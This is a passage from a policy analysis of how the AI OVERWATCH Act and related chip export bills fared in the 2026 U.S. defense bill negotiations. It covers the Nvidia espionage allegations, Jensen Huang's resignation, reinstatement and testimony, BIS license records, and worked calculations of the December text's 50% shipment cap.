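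The House addressed AI and chips in other ways. Its bill would set up a program for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list for Republican members, included an amendment from Vern Buchanan of Florida that would require the department to measure how much major weapons depend on older chips and plan to end its reliance on single foreign suppliers. Another amendment, from Kat Cammack of Florida, called for a study of Chinese materials in munitions and microelectronics. These proposals concern what the Pentagon buys and would add no limits to those BIS sets on Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

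### What the difference meant for the negotiators

Negotiators usually keep a provision that appears in both chambers' defense bills, since neither side has a reason to ask for its removal. Only the Senate bill contained the AI OVERWATCH Act, so House leaders could reject it or demand something in exchange. By September, Nvidia and AMD were reportedly pressing for its removal.

The chip measure was in a formally weaker position than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier. The full Senate had not passed its own defense bill, and the measure's place in that bill depended on an agreement that senators had not yet tested in public. Negotiators could still work from the committee's text and write a compromise without a formal conference, but a provision that has not passed a floor vote is easier to drop.

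The measure had an important advantage over the GAIN AI Act because a House committee had already approved a version of it 42–2, and the committee's chair, Mast, was its author. House leaders who wanted to remove it could not plausibly say that the responsible committee objected. They would have had to overrule Mast and explain to the committee's members why a bill they had supported in January was unacceptable in the fall.

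The July votes also gave Senate Democrats some leverage. Even with the absent senators counted on their side, Republicans had fallen at least five votes short of 60, so no compromise could pass the Senate without Democratic help. Warren and Schumer could ask for chip controls in return. But they had other priorities, including the war and the SAVE America Act, and might not insist on chip controls.

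Johnson, one of the leaders who would decide, gave supporters little encouragement on September 29, when he appeared beside Trump and technology executives including Huang after a White House meeting on AI. He promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

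## The Nvidia spying allegations and the December agreement

Johnson took a clearer position six weeks later, on November 12, the day Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Speaker told reporters that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for doing so. By December 3, House and Senate leaders had reportedly agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills into the defense bill. A compromise text followed on December 8, but neither chamber had yet voted on it.

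### The allegations and Huang's eleven days away

According to a Reuters story carried by The Korea Times, Huang stepped down after news reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom U.S. authorities suspect of spying for the Chinese government. Beijing has denied that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs advanced chips and lets Chinese firms use them remotely. The U.S. government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain Nvidia chips that export controls bar it from buying.

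In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) answered that he "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her". He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and he promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with government inquiries. His denial about chips was narrower than his denial about secrets. He said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, which does not rule out sales to a customer that deceived the company.

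The resignation took effect immediately, CBS News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). Huang also left the board, and chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive. Nvidia's shares fell more than 10% before the market opened, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

Nvidia's chair had said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, but it reinstated him days later (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump had called for his return in a social media post on Sunday, November 22, and Nvidia announced the reinstatement the next day. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and did not see his return as a national security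 risk. Trump also wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls.

Trump's assurance matters because the government holds whatever intelligence exists on Alice Huang, but he was hardly neutral. Jensen Huang later told senators that he had received two phone calls from Trump while he was out of the job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have administration officials reassure the board about Huang's return.

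### The push for a law

Lawmakers and advocates who supported chip controls said Congress had become more likely to tighten China's access to AI chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), published on November 10, two days before the resignation. These supporters had an interest in predicting that a bill would pass, so their predictions are weak evidence by themselves. Johnson's statement carried more weight because he would help decide what stayed in the defense bill, though he did not commit to any particular bill in the remarks Reuters quoted.

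By then, lawmakers were promoting at least four bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans in Congress were keen to attach new chip restrictions to the defense bill. Reuters also reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would respond to the allegations by restricting remote access.

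The AI OVERWATCH Act would do less about the conduct alleged at Megaspeed than the other bills would. The January bill's licensing requirement would not cover a Singapore company without a Chinese parent, so the Chip Security Act would do more about any smuggling, and the Remote Access Security Act would do more about any rentals to Chinese customers. The scandal did little to change the case for reviewing licensed H200 sales.

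The scandal made members of Congress less trusting of the officials who license chips. Lawmakers criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the government's oversight of Nvidia's exports and the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to an important trade blacklist. Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that senior White House officials were considering whether to push him out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also accused Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips, according to the headline of a PBS News segment.

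Distrust of Lutnick strengthens the argument for letting Congress see license applications before Commerce approves them. It also exposes a weakness in the bill, which would rely on Commerce to certify that a sale was safe. A member who thinks the department overlooked warnings about Megaspeed has little reason to trust its certifications about Alibaba.

### Huang before Congress

Mast and two other leading House Republicans had asked Huang in early November for a closed-door briefing about his relationship with Alice Huang. Congress expected him to testify before Thanksgiving (November 26), but he came the following week, after returning to his job. House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. On December 3 he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, whose invitation he had declined in June.

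At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Republicans pressed him as hard as Democrats did. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety. Pete Ricketts, a cosponsor of the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, questioned his credibility and wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board.

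*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows Warren moving the discussion away from the spying allegations. She thought the main questions were how Huang had raised Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that". She had been making that argument since the H200 decision, and it did not depend on whether Alice Huang was a spy.

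Banks used his time to ask about lobbying. According to Faisal, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists the year before to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. Nvidia reported spending $4.9 million on all its lobbying in 2025, so Banks seems to have attributed the whole year's spending to a single bill.

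His question implies that Huang had moved toward accepting controls, but Huang's written statement was more guarded. He said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply, "whatever the policy outcome". One of the principles he listed was that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made the first half of that principle a legal duty. His other principles included the old argument for exports, that the world's AI should run on American technology.

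Nvidia had also begun to offer its own remedies. Huang told the committee that the company had created the positions of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. On November 30 Nvidia announced that specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking processors. These steps address smuggling but would not limit the number of H200s Nvidia could sell to China under license, sales that the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress contest.

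The inquiry continued after the hearing. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Tom Cotton, another Republican cosponsor of the chip bill, intended to pursue the Nvidia investigation even if it implicated Trump, according to a Political Wire headline on the day of the hearing.

### What the White House said, and did not say

Bessent made the administration's clearest statement on new restrictions on November 20, when he told CNBC, "The proper chip restrictions are in place," as quoted in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). He was talking about older Nvidia chips, and noted that the administration had moved that week to curb China's remote access to newer ones.

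Bessent's position, taken with his criticism of Lutnick, was that the rules were adequate but Commerce had failed to enforce them. This is a coherent argument against the AI OVERWATCH Act's H200 provisions. If smuggling is the problem, a new review of legal sales would add work for the same officials without stopping the smuggling. The argument is much weaker against the Blackwell ban, which covers chips that Trump himself wanted to keep out of China.

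The day before Bessent's interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of Commerce's chip licenses. A BIS spokesperson replied that the records showed the department's "long track record of transparency with Congress". That may fairly describe how Congress learned about the licenses after they were approved, but the bill would give Congress 30 days to object before approval.

As of December 3, the White House had taken no public position on including the chip measures in the defense bill. Bessent's remark was much weaker than the White House's appeal a year earlier to reject the GAIN AI Act, since he neither told Congress to remove anything nor threatened a veto.

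Trump may have stayed silent because he was willing to accept the measures, or because his staff were bargaining over them in private. He also had a political reason to keep quiet, since he had just helped return Huang to his job while Republican senators were investigating Nvidia. His silence meant that Republican leaders could go ahead without openly defying him, which few of them had been willing to do over the H200.

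### Scott's approval and the text of December 8

On December 3, Politico reported that Senate Banking chair Tim Scott had "for the first time signaled his support" for the chip bills, according to a passage quoted by Political Wire. Scott, whose committee is responsible for Banks's bill, had gone more than seven months without publicly backing it.

Faisal's account, which draws partly on Bloomberg, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, after House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. Politico more cautiously referred to measures that committee members "want included". The two accounts are compatible, but only Faisal's presents the matter as settled. That version is consistent with the release of a compromise five days later and with Bloomberg's expectation, which Faisal cites, that leaders would publish the text within days.

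Faisal does not date the leaders' agreement. On November 10 Reuters still described the three measures as candidates for "possible inclusion," so the leaders probably reached it in the roughly three weeks before Scott's announcement. Negotiators made at least one concession, softening the MATCH Act so that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Scott may have insisted on such changes before agreeing, but Faisal does not connect them to his decision.

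Scott signed off shortly before opening the televised hearing with Huang. The timing was convenient, because it would have been awkward to question Nvidia about chips in China while holding up three bills on the subject. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said in his opening remarks, quoted in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Taken literally, that would rule out all H200 sales, which goes further than the bill he had just approved. According to Faisal, the bill gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for chips below the Blackwell class.

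Scott, the Republican chair, was still optimistic four days later. In a Fox News interview described in EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026), he said three major bills could accompany the next legislation that Congress passed and the president signed, and he was confident they could pass in December. This forecast was not a promise from Trump. Scott also called for testimony from Nvidia's board and from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

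### How much the scandal mattered

By July, almost four months before Huang resigned, senators had already arranged to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defense bill, so the allegations were not the reason for its inclusion. The act was grouped with the same two other measures in July, November and December, and it already had support from both parties in each chamber.

But the Senate's bill had also included the GAIN AI Act the year before, and that act did not become law. As late as September, neither Johnson nor Scott had publicly promised to keep the chip measures, which Nvidia and AMD were lobbying against.

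Both men had changed their minds by December 3, and the White House was not visibly resisting. The scandal is the most likely reason for such a quick change. Huang had been Nvidia's best lobbyist, with access to Trump and to the congressional leaders who would settle the text. In the weeks when those leaders were deciding, he lost his job, got it back with the president's help and then had to answer questions about Megaspeed. A leader who removed the chip measures would have seemed to be doing Nvidia a favor during the scandal.

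Other events in November also helped the bill, though some of them grew out of the scandal. The license records showed members specifically what Commerce had approved. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China even where it had permission, so a law restricting those sales threatened less of its current business than it had seemed to in January. The chip measures might have survived without any of this because both parties supported them, but the fate of the GAIN AI Act makes that hard to assume. The scandal probably did more to keep the bill in the package than to get it there.

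### From a draft to a law

The latest stage reached was a text, and not yet a numbered bill. The U.S. House of Representatives document carries the time 5:30 p.m. on December 8. It names Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, as the member introducing it, but leaves blank both the bill number and the committee that would receive it. At that hour, the measure stood as follows:

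| Step | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaders agree to include the chip bills | Reported as done by December 3 |
| Negotiators produce a compromise text | Done |
| House votes on the compromise | Not yet |
| Senate votes on the compromise | Not yet |
| President signs or vetoes it | Not yet |

The House's 216–212 vote in July does not count toward these steps because it was on the House's own version. The House's July instruction to attach the SAVE America Act covered only H.R. 8800, so it does not apply to a new bill. None of the new text's nine divisions is named for the SAVE America Act, but the last is a catch-all called "Other Matters", so the titles alone cannot show that negotiators left the act out.

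The other divisions include an intelligence authorization, a water projects bill, a forest management bill and a State Department authorization named after Jeanne Shaheen, one of the Democratic sponsors of the Senate chip bill. They give members reasons to vote yes that are unrelated to chips or the Pentagon. A large package can also attract opponents, as the July version did over the war with Iran.

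Congress also had little time. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. If Congress sent the defense bill to Trump on December 22, his ten days to sign or veto it would run out on January 2, the day before the session ends. If the bill reached him later and Congress adjourned before the ten days were up, he could block it by not signing it, and Congress could not override him.

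Trump has vetoed a defense bill before. On December 23, 2020, he vetoed the one for fiscal 2021, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. The House overrode the veto 322–87, and the Senate followed 81–13 on January 1, 2021. Members who would never override a veto to stop one sale of H200s might do so for the whole defense bill, but only if it reached Trump early enough for Congress to vote again.

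## What the December text would require

The December text would bar BIS from licensing exports of the strongest American AI chips to China, and would cap chip shipments there. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a dispatch from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, puts the cap on shipments to China and Macau at 50% of what end users in the United States receive. Neither the January bill nor S. 4456, the Senate version, had a volume limit. The ban seems to have become shorter. Faisal, writing four days before the date on the text, reported that it would last at least 18 months and that Congress would have 30 days to block other sales of advanced chips.

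If those reports are right, the December text would limit China's purchases of computing power more reliably than the January bill would have. But it might let Trump approve Blackwell sales before leaving office, which the January bill would have made almost impossible.

### What Banks had already changed

Most of S. 4456 matches the amendment Mast offered in June. It has the same technical limits and certifications, and it would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until Congress received the AI strategy. The main difference is that Banks left out the joint resolution. Under Mast's amendment, as the House Rules Committee posted it, BIS could not issue a license if Congress enacted a resolution against the sale within 30 days. Under S. 4456, BIS would send the two committees the same papers and could issue the license after 30 days. FDD Action described the Senate bill as requiring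 certifications and notice, and did not mention a vote.

The lost resolution gave Congress no more power than an ordinary law against the sale, because the president could veto either one. S. 4456 leaves Congress free to pass such a law. The fast-track procedure in H.R. 6875 as introduced would have made more difference, but Mast had already dropped it from later versions. Banks's version also avoids the June amendment's mismatched summer deadlines.

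Unlike Banks's bill, Mast's amendment also required the secretary of defense to report each year on how the Chinese military uses AI and exploits American chips. Supporters of the bill could show that Chinese military units had asked for Nvidia chips, but not how many they received. The reports might have helped establish that number.

S. 4456 would close several loopholes. It covers servers and other products that contain a covered chip, so Nvidia could not avoid the limits by selling whole computers. It also covers transfers within a country. If River Cloud, the invented Chinese company, bought 10,000 H200s and wanted to resell half of them to another Chinese company, the resale would need its own license and its own notice to Congress. BIS would have to measure chips by the formula in force on January 1, 2026, so it could not get around the 21,000 limit by changing how it calculates the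 score.

### The ban on the strongest chips

According to RIA Novosti, the December text would require the Commerce Department to deny all license applications for the most advanced chips from companies in countries of concern. BIS already reviews Blackwell applications under a presumption of denial, but it can still approve a sale if the president wants it to. A legal requirement to deny them would remove that option. S. 4456 has no waiver, and neither RIA Novosti nor Faisal mentions one in the December text.

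The agency lists China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea among the countries of concern. Belarus is new, since S. 4456 does not name it, but the secretary of state could add it under that bill from the list of countries under a U.S. arms embargo. The negotiators may have added Belarus by name or applied the ban to every country on the embargo list. The second approach would cover many more countries without a decision by the secretary. Belarus buys few AI chips, but its close ties with Russia make it a possible route for chips going there.

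The range of companies the ban covers could matter more. In RIA Novosti's paraphrase, the ban applies to companies located or registered in a country of concern. Every earlier version also covered those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Without that clause, River Cloud could order B200s through a subsidiary in Singapore. This loophole is so obvious that RIA Novosti probably left the clause out when it shortened the text.

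The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still stop such an order under its own rules. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule scheduled for publication on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. But BIS could change that rule without congressional approval.

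### When the 18 months would end

The January bill and S. 4456 have no end date for the ban. They let BIS revise the technical limits 24 months after Congress receives the strategy. The 18 months that Faisal reported could work in either of two ways:

- **The ban could expire.** BIS would then go back to deciding Blackwell applications under its own rules. Banks's office pointed toward this reading in July, when it described an 18-month extension of Trump's existing ban.
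- **The limits could become open to revision.** The ban would continue until BIS raised them. Mast's original bill had an 18-month wait of this kind, and Faisal's "at least" fits this reading better.

If the ban expired, its supporters would need a new law to keep it, which the president could veto. If it continued until BIS revised the limits, an administration that wanted to allow sales would have to revise them openly. S. 4456 keeps the January bill's procedure for revising them.

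Either way, the 18-month period could move the decision into Trump's term. If Trump signed the bill on January 1, 2027, and the period began that day, it would end on July 1, 2028, more than six months before his term ends on January 20, 2029. If he signed the January bill on the same day instead, its 24-month period would end before he left office only if the administration finished the strategy within 19 days.

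The December text might instead count the 18 months from when Congress receives a strategy, as Mast's original bill did. The period would then end during Trump's term if the strategy arrived before July 20, 2027. An administration that wanted to sell Blackwell chips would have a reason to finish the strategy early.

The ban may also be weak against chips that Nvidia has not yet designed. S. 4456 keeps the January bill's stricter limits for chips that first went on the market after January 1, 2026. Faisal describes the ban in the defense bill as covering "Blackwell-calibre" chips. If the negotiators dropped the stricter limits for new chips, Nvidia could design a chip for China with a score of 20,900, about 30% more powerful than the H200, and BIS could license it.

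### What would remain possible for the H200

BIS could still license the H200 case by case, but the December text would add at least one condition, the volume cap. If River Cloud ordered 10,000 H200s and the cap applied to each product separately, the exporter would need to have shipped at least 20,000 to American end users, and more if it had other Chinese customers. According to Faisal, Congress would then have 30 days to block the license.

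The form that power would take is less clear. The 30-day window that Faisal reported could involve a joint resolution like Mast's, or it could be the waiting period in S. 4456, during which Congress might pass an ordinary law. In both cases the president would keep his veto. Advance notice seems to have survived. It gives members time to object and makes it harder for BIS to approve a sale quietly.

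It is unclear whether the December text would cancel existing licenses, as the January bill and S. 4456 would. Neither Faisal nor RIA Novosti mentions cancellation. Nvidia had already stopped selling H200s under license, so canceling the licenses would have little immediate effect on its sales. But if they stayed valid, Nvidia could resume shipments under them without new notice to Congress, because the 30-day period would apply only to future applications.

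### The three versions compared

| | January bill | S. 4456 | December text, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | Data-center chips from about the H20 upward; licenses banned at a score of 21,000, and at lower scores for new chips | Same limits | Licenses banned for Blackwell-class chips; H200-class chips still eligible |
| Length of the ban | No end date; BIS can revise the limits 24 months after the strategy | Same | At least 18 months |
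| Review by Congress | 30 days' notice; a joint resolution can block the sale if it becomes law | 30 days' notice; no joint resolution | 30 days to block a sale |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Canceled | Not mentioned |
| Volume limit | None | None | 50% of shipments to U.S. end users |
| Exports to allies | License exemption for trusted U.S. companies | Same | Not mentioned |

The cap is the most important addition because only the January rule had previously limited the total, and BIS could loosen that rule whenever the president wanted. A cap in law would stay until Congress changed it.

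The shorter ban is the most important concession because it affects the part of the bill that would be hardest for a president to get around. Trump has said that Blackwell chips should stay out of China, so the ban may change little in its first months. It would matter if he changed his mind during trade negotiations. An 18-month limit would give both governments a date to plan around, and Chinese negotiators might prefer to wait for the ban to expire.

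A cap could also make some sales easier to approve. S. 4456 requires BIS to certify that a sale would not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power. If the December text kept that requirement, BIS could argue that Congress had accepted Chinese purchases of up to half the American volume.

Arithmetic alone would not settle that argument, because the result depends on how the lead is measured. Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of computing power and China has 100. If the United States adds 100 and China adds 50, the American lead grows from 900 units to 950, but the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to about 7 to 1. An official could then certify the sale only by measuring the lead as a difference rather than a ratio.

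### Working out the 50% limit

In a close translation of the Russian text printed by RIA Novosti, the cap limits the total volume of "the relevant integrated circuits" shipped to China and Macau to 50% of the volume of such chips shipped to customers for end use in the United States. "Volume" could mean the number of chips or their combined processing performance. "Relevant" may stand for "covered," which in S. 4456 includes Blackwell chips as well as the H200. The limit could apply to each product separately or to everything a company sells.

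Consider Alder, an invented American chipmaker with two products. In one year it ships the following to end users in the United States:

- 100,000 Model A chips, each with a score of 16,000, close to the H200's;
- 400,000 Model B chips, each with a score of 36,000, the same as the B200's.

Only Model A is weak enough for BIS to license for China. If the limit applies to each product, Alder can send half as many Model A chips to China as it ships at home:

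100,000 × 50% = 50,000

Counting processing performance gives the same answer, because every Model A chip has the same score.

The result changes if the limit applies to the whole company. Alder shipped 500,000 chips at home, so counting chips would let it send 250,000 to China. All of them would be Model A, although it sold only 100,000 of those to Americans. Counting processing performance gives an even higher limit. Alder's shipments at home add up to:

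(100,000 × 16,000) + (400,000 × 36,000) = 16 billion

Half of that is 8 billion, which is equivalent to 500,000 Model A chips:

8 billion ÷ 16,000 = 500,000

| Alder's limit on Model A chips for China | Counting chips | Counting processing performance |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each product | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Limit for the whole company | 250,000 | 500,000 |

The loosest reading allows ten times as many chips as the strictest. It would also let Alder export more of the older Model A chips to China when American companies bought more of the Blackwell-class Model B chips.

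Congress could avoid this by leaving out of the calculation any chip that BIS may not license for China. Alder's company-wide limit would then fall back to 50,000. But the choice between counting chips and counting performance would still matter for a company with several weaker products. Suppose Alder also ships 60,000 Model C chips at home, each with a score of 4,000. Counting chips, it could send 80,000 Model A chips to China:

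(100,000 + 60,000) × 50% = 80,000

Counting processing performance, it could send 57,500:

[(100,000 × 16,000) + (60,000 × 4,000)] × 50% ÷ 16,000 = 57,500

Counting chips is more generous here because Alder can sell weak chips at home and use them to justify exporting stronger ones. A per-product limit avoids both problems. It is also the most likely reading, since the January rule sets its cap that way and the wording RIA Novosti quoted closely resembles the rule's. A chipmaker would still have reason to argue for a company-wide limit if the final wording allowed one.

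The period over which BIS counts shipments could matter even more. Khawam's ceiling of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips under the January rule implies about 1.8 million shipped to American users, which makes sense only if sales from earlier years count. The Institute for Progress found that recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, a year's sales would come to 92,000. If the cap counted only the current year, the limit would be at most 46,000, even if every buyer were American:

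23,000 × 4 × 50% = 46,000

That is about a twentieth of Khawam's figure. A yearly cap on each product would also tighten automatically as American customers moved to newer chips, while a cumulative cap would still count the large sales of 2024.

The words "end use in the United States" make the limit harder to check. If an American cloud company bought 20,000 of Alder's Model A chips and installed them in Norway, they would not count toward Alder's American total. That total would fall to 80,000, and Alder's limit for China would fall to 40,000. Alder would need to know where its customers put their chips, and BIS would need a way to check what Alder told it.

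The negotiators could answer some of these questions outside the bill, in a joint explanatory statement describing how they reconciled the two chambers' bills. Section 5 of the House text concerns this statement. BIS could use the statement as a guide when writing the rules for the cap, and a court could consult it if the law's wording were ambiguous, but the statement could not override a clear provision in the law.

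### Rented chips and sales to allies

The defense bill would also address Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. Faisal reported that it includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. S. 4456 mentions remote access only in the security standards for trusted American companies.

BIS had acted on remote access a few weeks earlier. Its November rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online stores and social media companies use, because BIS does not consider them the same kind of threat.

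The rule controls chip exports, so it seems to restrict data centers less if they already have all the chips they need. The language McCormick backed would strengthen the rule most if it also covered the rental of chips already installed. Even if the language only repeated the rule, a later administration would have to go back to Congress to withdraw the restriction.

The November rule also reduces the value of the bill's license exemption for trusted American companies. Under S. 4456, BIS would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the standards for that exemption, so the restrictions on China would start well before the benefits for cloud companies.

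The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file certain reports. This route is simpler than the bill's exemption, so an American cloud company building a data center in Malaysia would have little use for the bill's exemption as long as the rule stayed in force. The bill's exemption would matter more in countries where American companies still needed a license, and it would protect them if BIS later tightened the rule. If the negotiators left the exemption out of the bill, the controls on China would be just as strong, but the bill would lose one of the features that had attracted support from the technology industry.

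The two companion bills would apply to other parts of the supply chain. Faisal reported that the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Location tracking could show that a server bound for Malaysia had been smuggled into China, while inventory checks might miss it until the next count. Neither would show who was using an H200 sent to China legally, so BIS would still have to rely on the buyer for that information.

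The MATCH Act would give countries that make chipmaking machines 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If Trump signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the deadline would fall on May 31. The act would affect both ASML and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and it would cover servicing as well as sales. Chinese factories need regular maintenance and spare parts to keep their existing machines running, so the effect on Huawei's chip supply would depend partly on how often Washington let ASML service restricted machines.

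## Whether the bill changed export policy in 2026

As of December 8, no part of the AI OVERWATCH Act was law, so it had not legally blocked any chip sales. By mid-May, BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a quarter that began after Banks announced that the act was in the Senate's defense bill. Those figures make it hard to argue that the act restrained the administration, though a pending bill can have less visible effects.

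A bill can affect policy in three ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- **Binding law:** BIS would refuse or cancel licenses because a statute required it, and would send its certifications to the two committees. This can't happen before a bill becomes law.
- **Pressure on the administration:** Officials might tighten the rules to satisfy the bill's supporters or to make a law seem unnecessary. Internal messages, changed drafts or officials' own explanations would be good evidence of this. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because many other things happened in the same months.
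- **Changes by companies or China:** Nvidia might avoid orders that it expected Congress to cancel, or Chinese customers might look for computing power elsewhere. Statements to investors, canceled contracts or Chinese government instructions that mentioned the bill would show this.

### What BIS approved

Mast published BIS's license records on November 19. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 across 21 license applications as of May 11, 2026, PBS News reported. The totals come from a BIS summary of that date, so the records don't include licenses granted later. The records cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

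Congress published the licenses under a power it had held since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce must hand over license applications when the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee asks for them, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks. The committee can then make them public if keeping them secret would be against the national interest. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the committee voted to do so on November 19.

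Four of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies by the time Mast released the records, but only Tencent was on it when BIS compiled the summary.

| Buyer | Chips approved by May 11 | Joined the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |
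| All other buyers | 607,868 | – |

McGuire found it "astonishing" that listed companies accounted for more than 30% of the chips, and doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. The four companies' share of the approvals comes to about 31%:

272,000 ÷ 879,868 ≈ 0.31

McGuire's point is strongest for Tencent, whose share was 17%. BIS could not have known for certain that the Pentagon would list the other three companies. He also spoke of chips "sent to China", but the records show permissions, not deliveries.

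If the January bill had been in force, its certification about military ties would have made at least the 150,000 chips approved for Tencent very hard to license.

The intermediaries named in Nvidia's applications included Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast called fake companies and suspected fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had found empty offices at both, and links to sanctioned companies. Yet every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales through the two firms. He said only that it would be a tremendous concern "if" it had.

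BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies requested, or about one in four. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, inferred from this that the agency was not approving everything it received. Tencent's case fits that view, since Nvidia had applied on December 19, 2025 to send it 445,000 H200s, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on the documents. But the difference between requests and approvals is not a reliable count of refusals, because sellers who expect cuts may ask for more than they need and some requests may still have been waiting for a decision on May 11.

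### How many chips reached China

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. In the May records, the agency marked the approved licenses "approved, not shipped". Reuters reported that month that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s and none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

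Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of the total. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the Hopper generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, as told in Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not give a number of chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 each, the sum would buy between 60,000 and 96,000:

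$2.4 billion ÷ $40,000 = 60,000

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000

That is 7% to 11% of the number BIS had approved by May. The true figure could be lower if the revenue includes whole servers or networking equipment. The estimate leaves out AMD's sales and Nvidia's small shipments in the previous quarter. Even so, the chips added far less computing power than the bill's supporters had feared. If Khawam's estimate of Chinese production in 2026 is right, 96,000 H200s would equal about a fifth of it.

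Beijing is probably a large part of the reason sales were low. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, attributed the low sales to China's failure to authorize imports, which is consistent with Beijing having earlier told companies to pause their orders. Nvidia reported little interest in the May licenses, which is hard to reconcile with applications for 3.4 million chips unless something other than weak demand was holding buyers back.

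The U.S. licensing process also slowed the sales. An Nvidia spokesperson said the review had taken more than half a year and that approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. By the time the U.S. issued usable licenses, Chinese companies had spent months making other plans.

The largest change in H200 exports during the autumn was Nvidia's own decision. Kress announced on the November 17 call that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, and its sales forecast included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS had not withdrawn the licenses, and the company's spokesperson confirmed three days later that shipments had stopped despite the earlier approvals.

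### The November rule on rented chips

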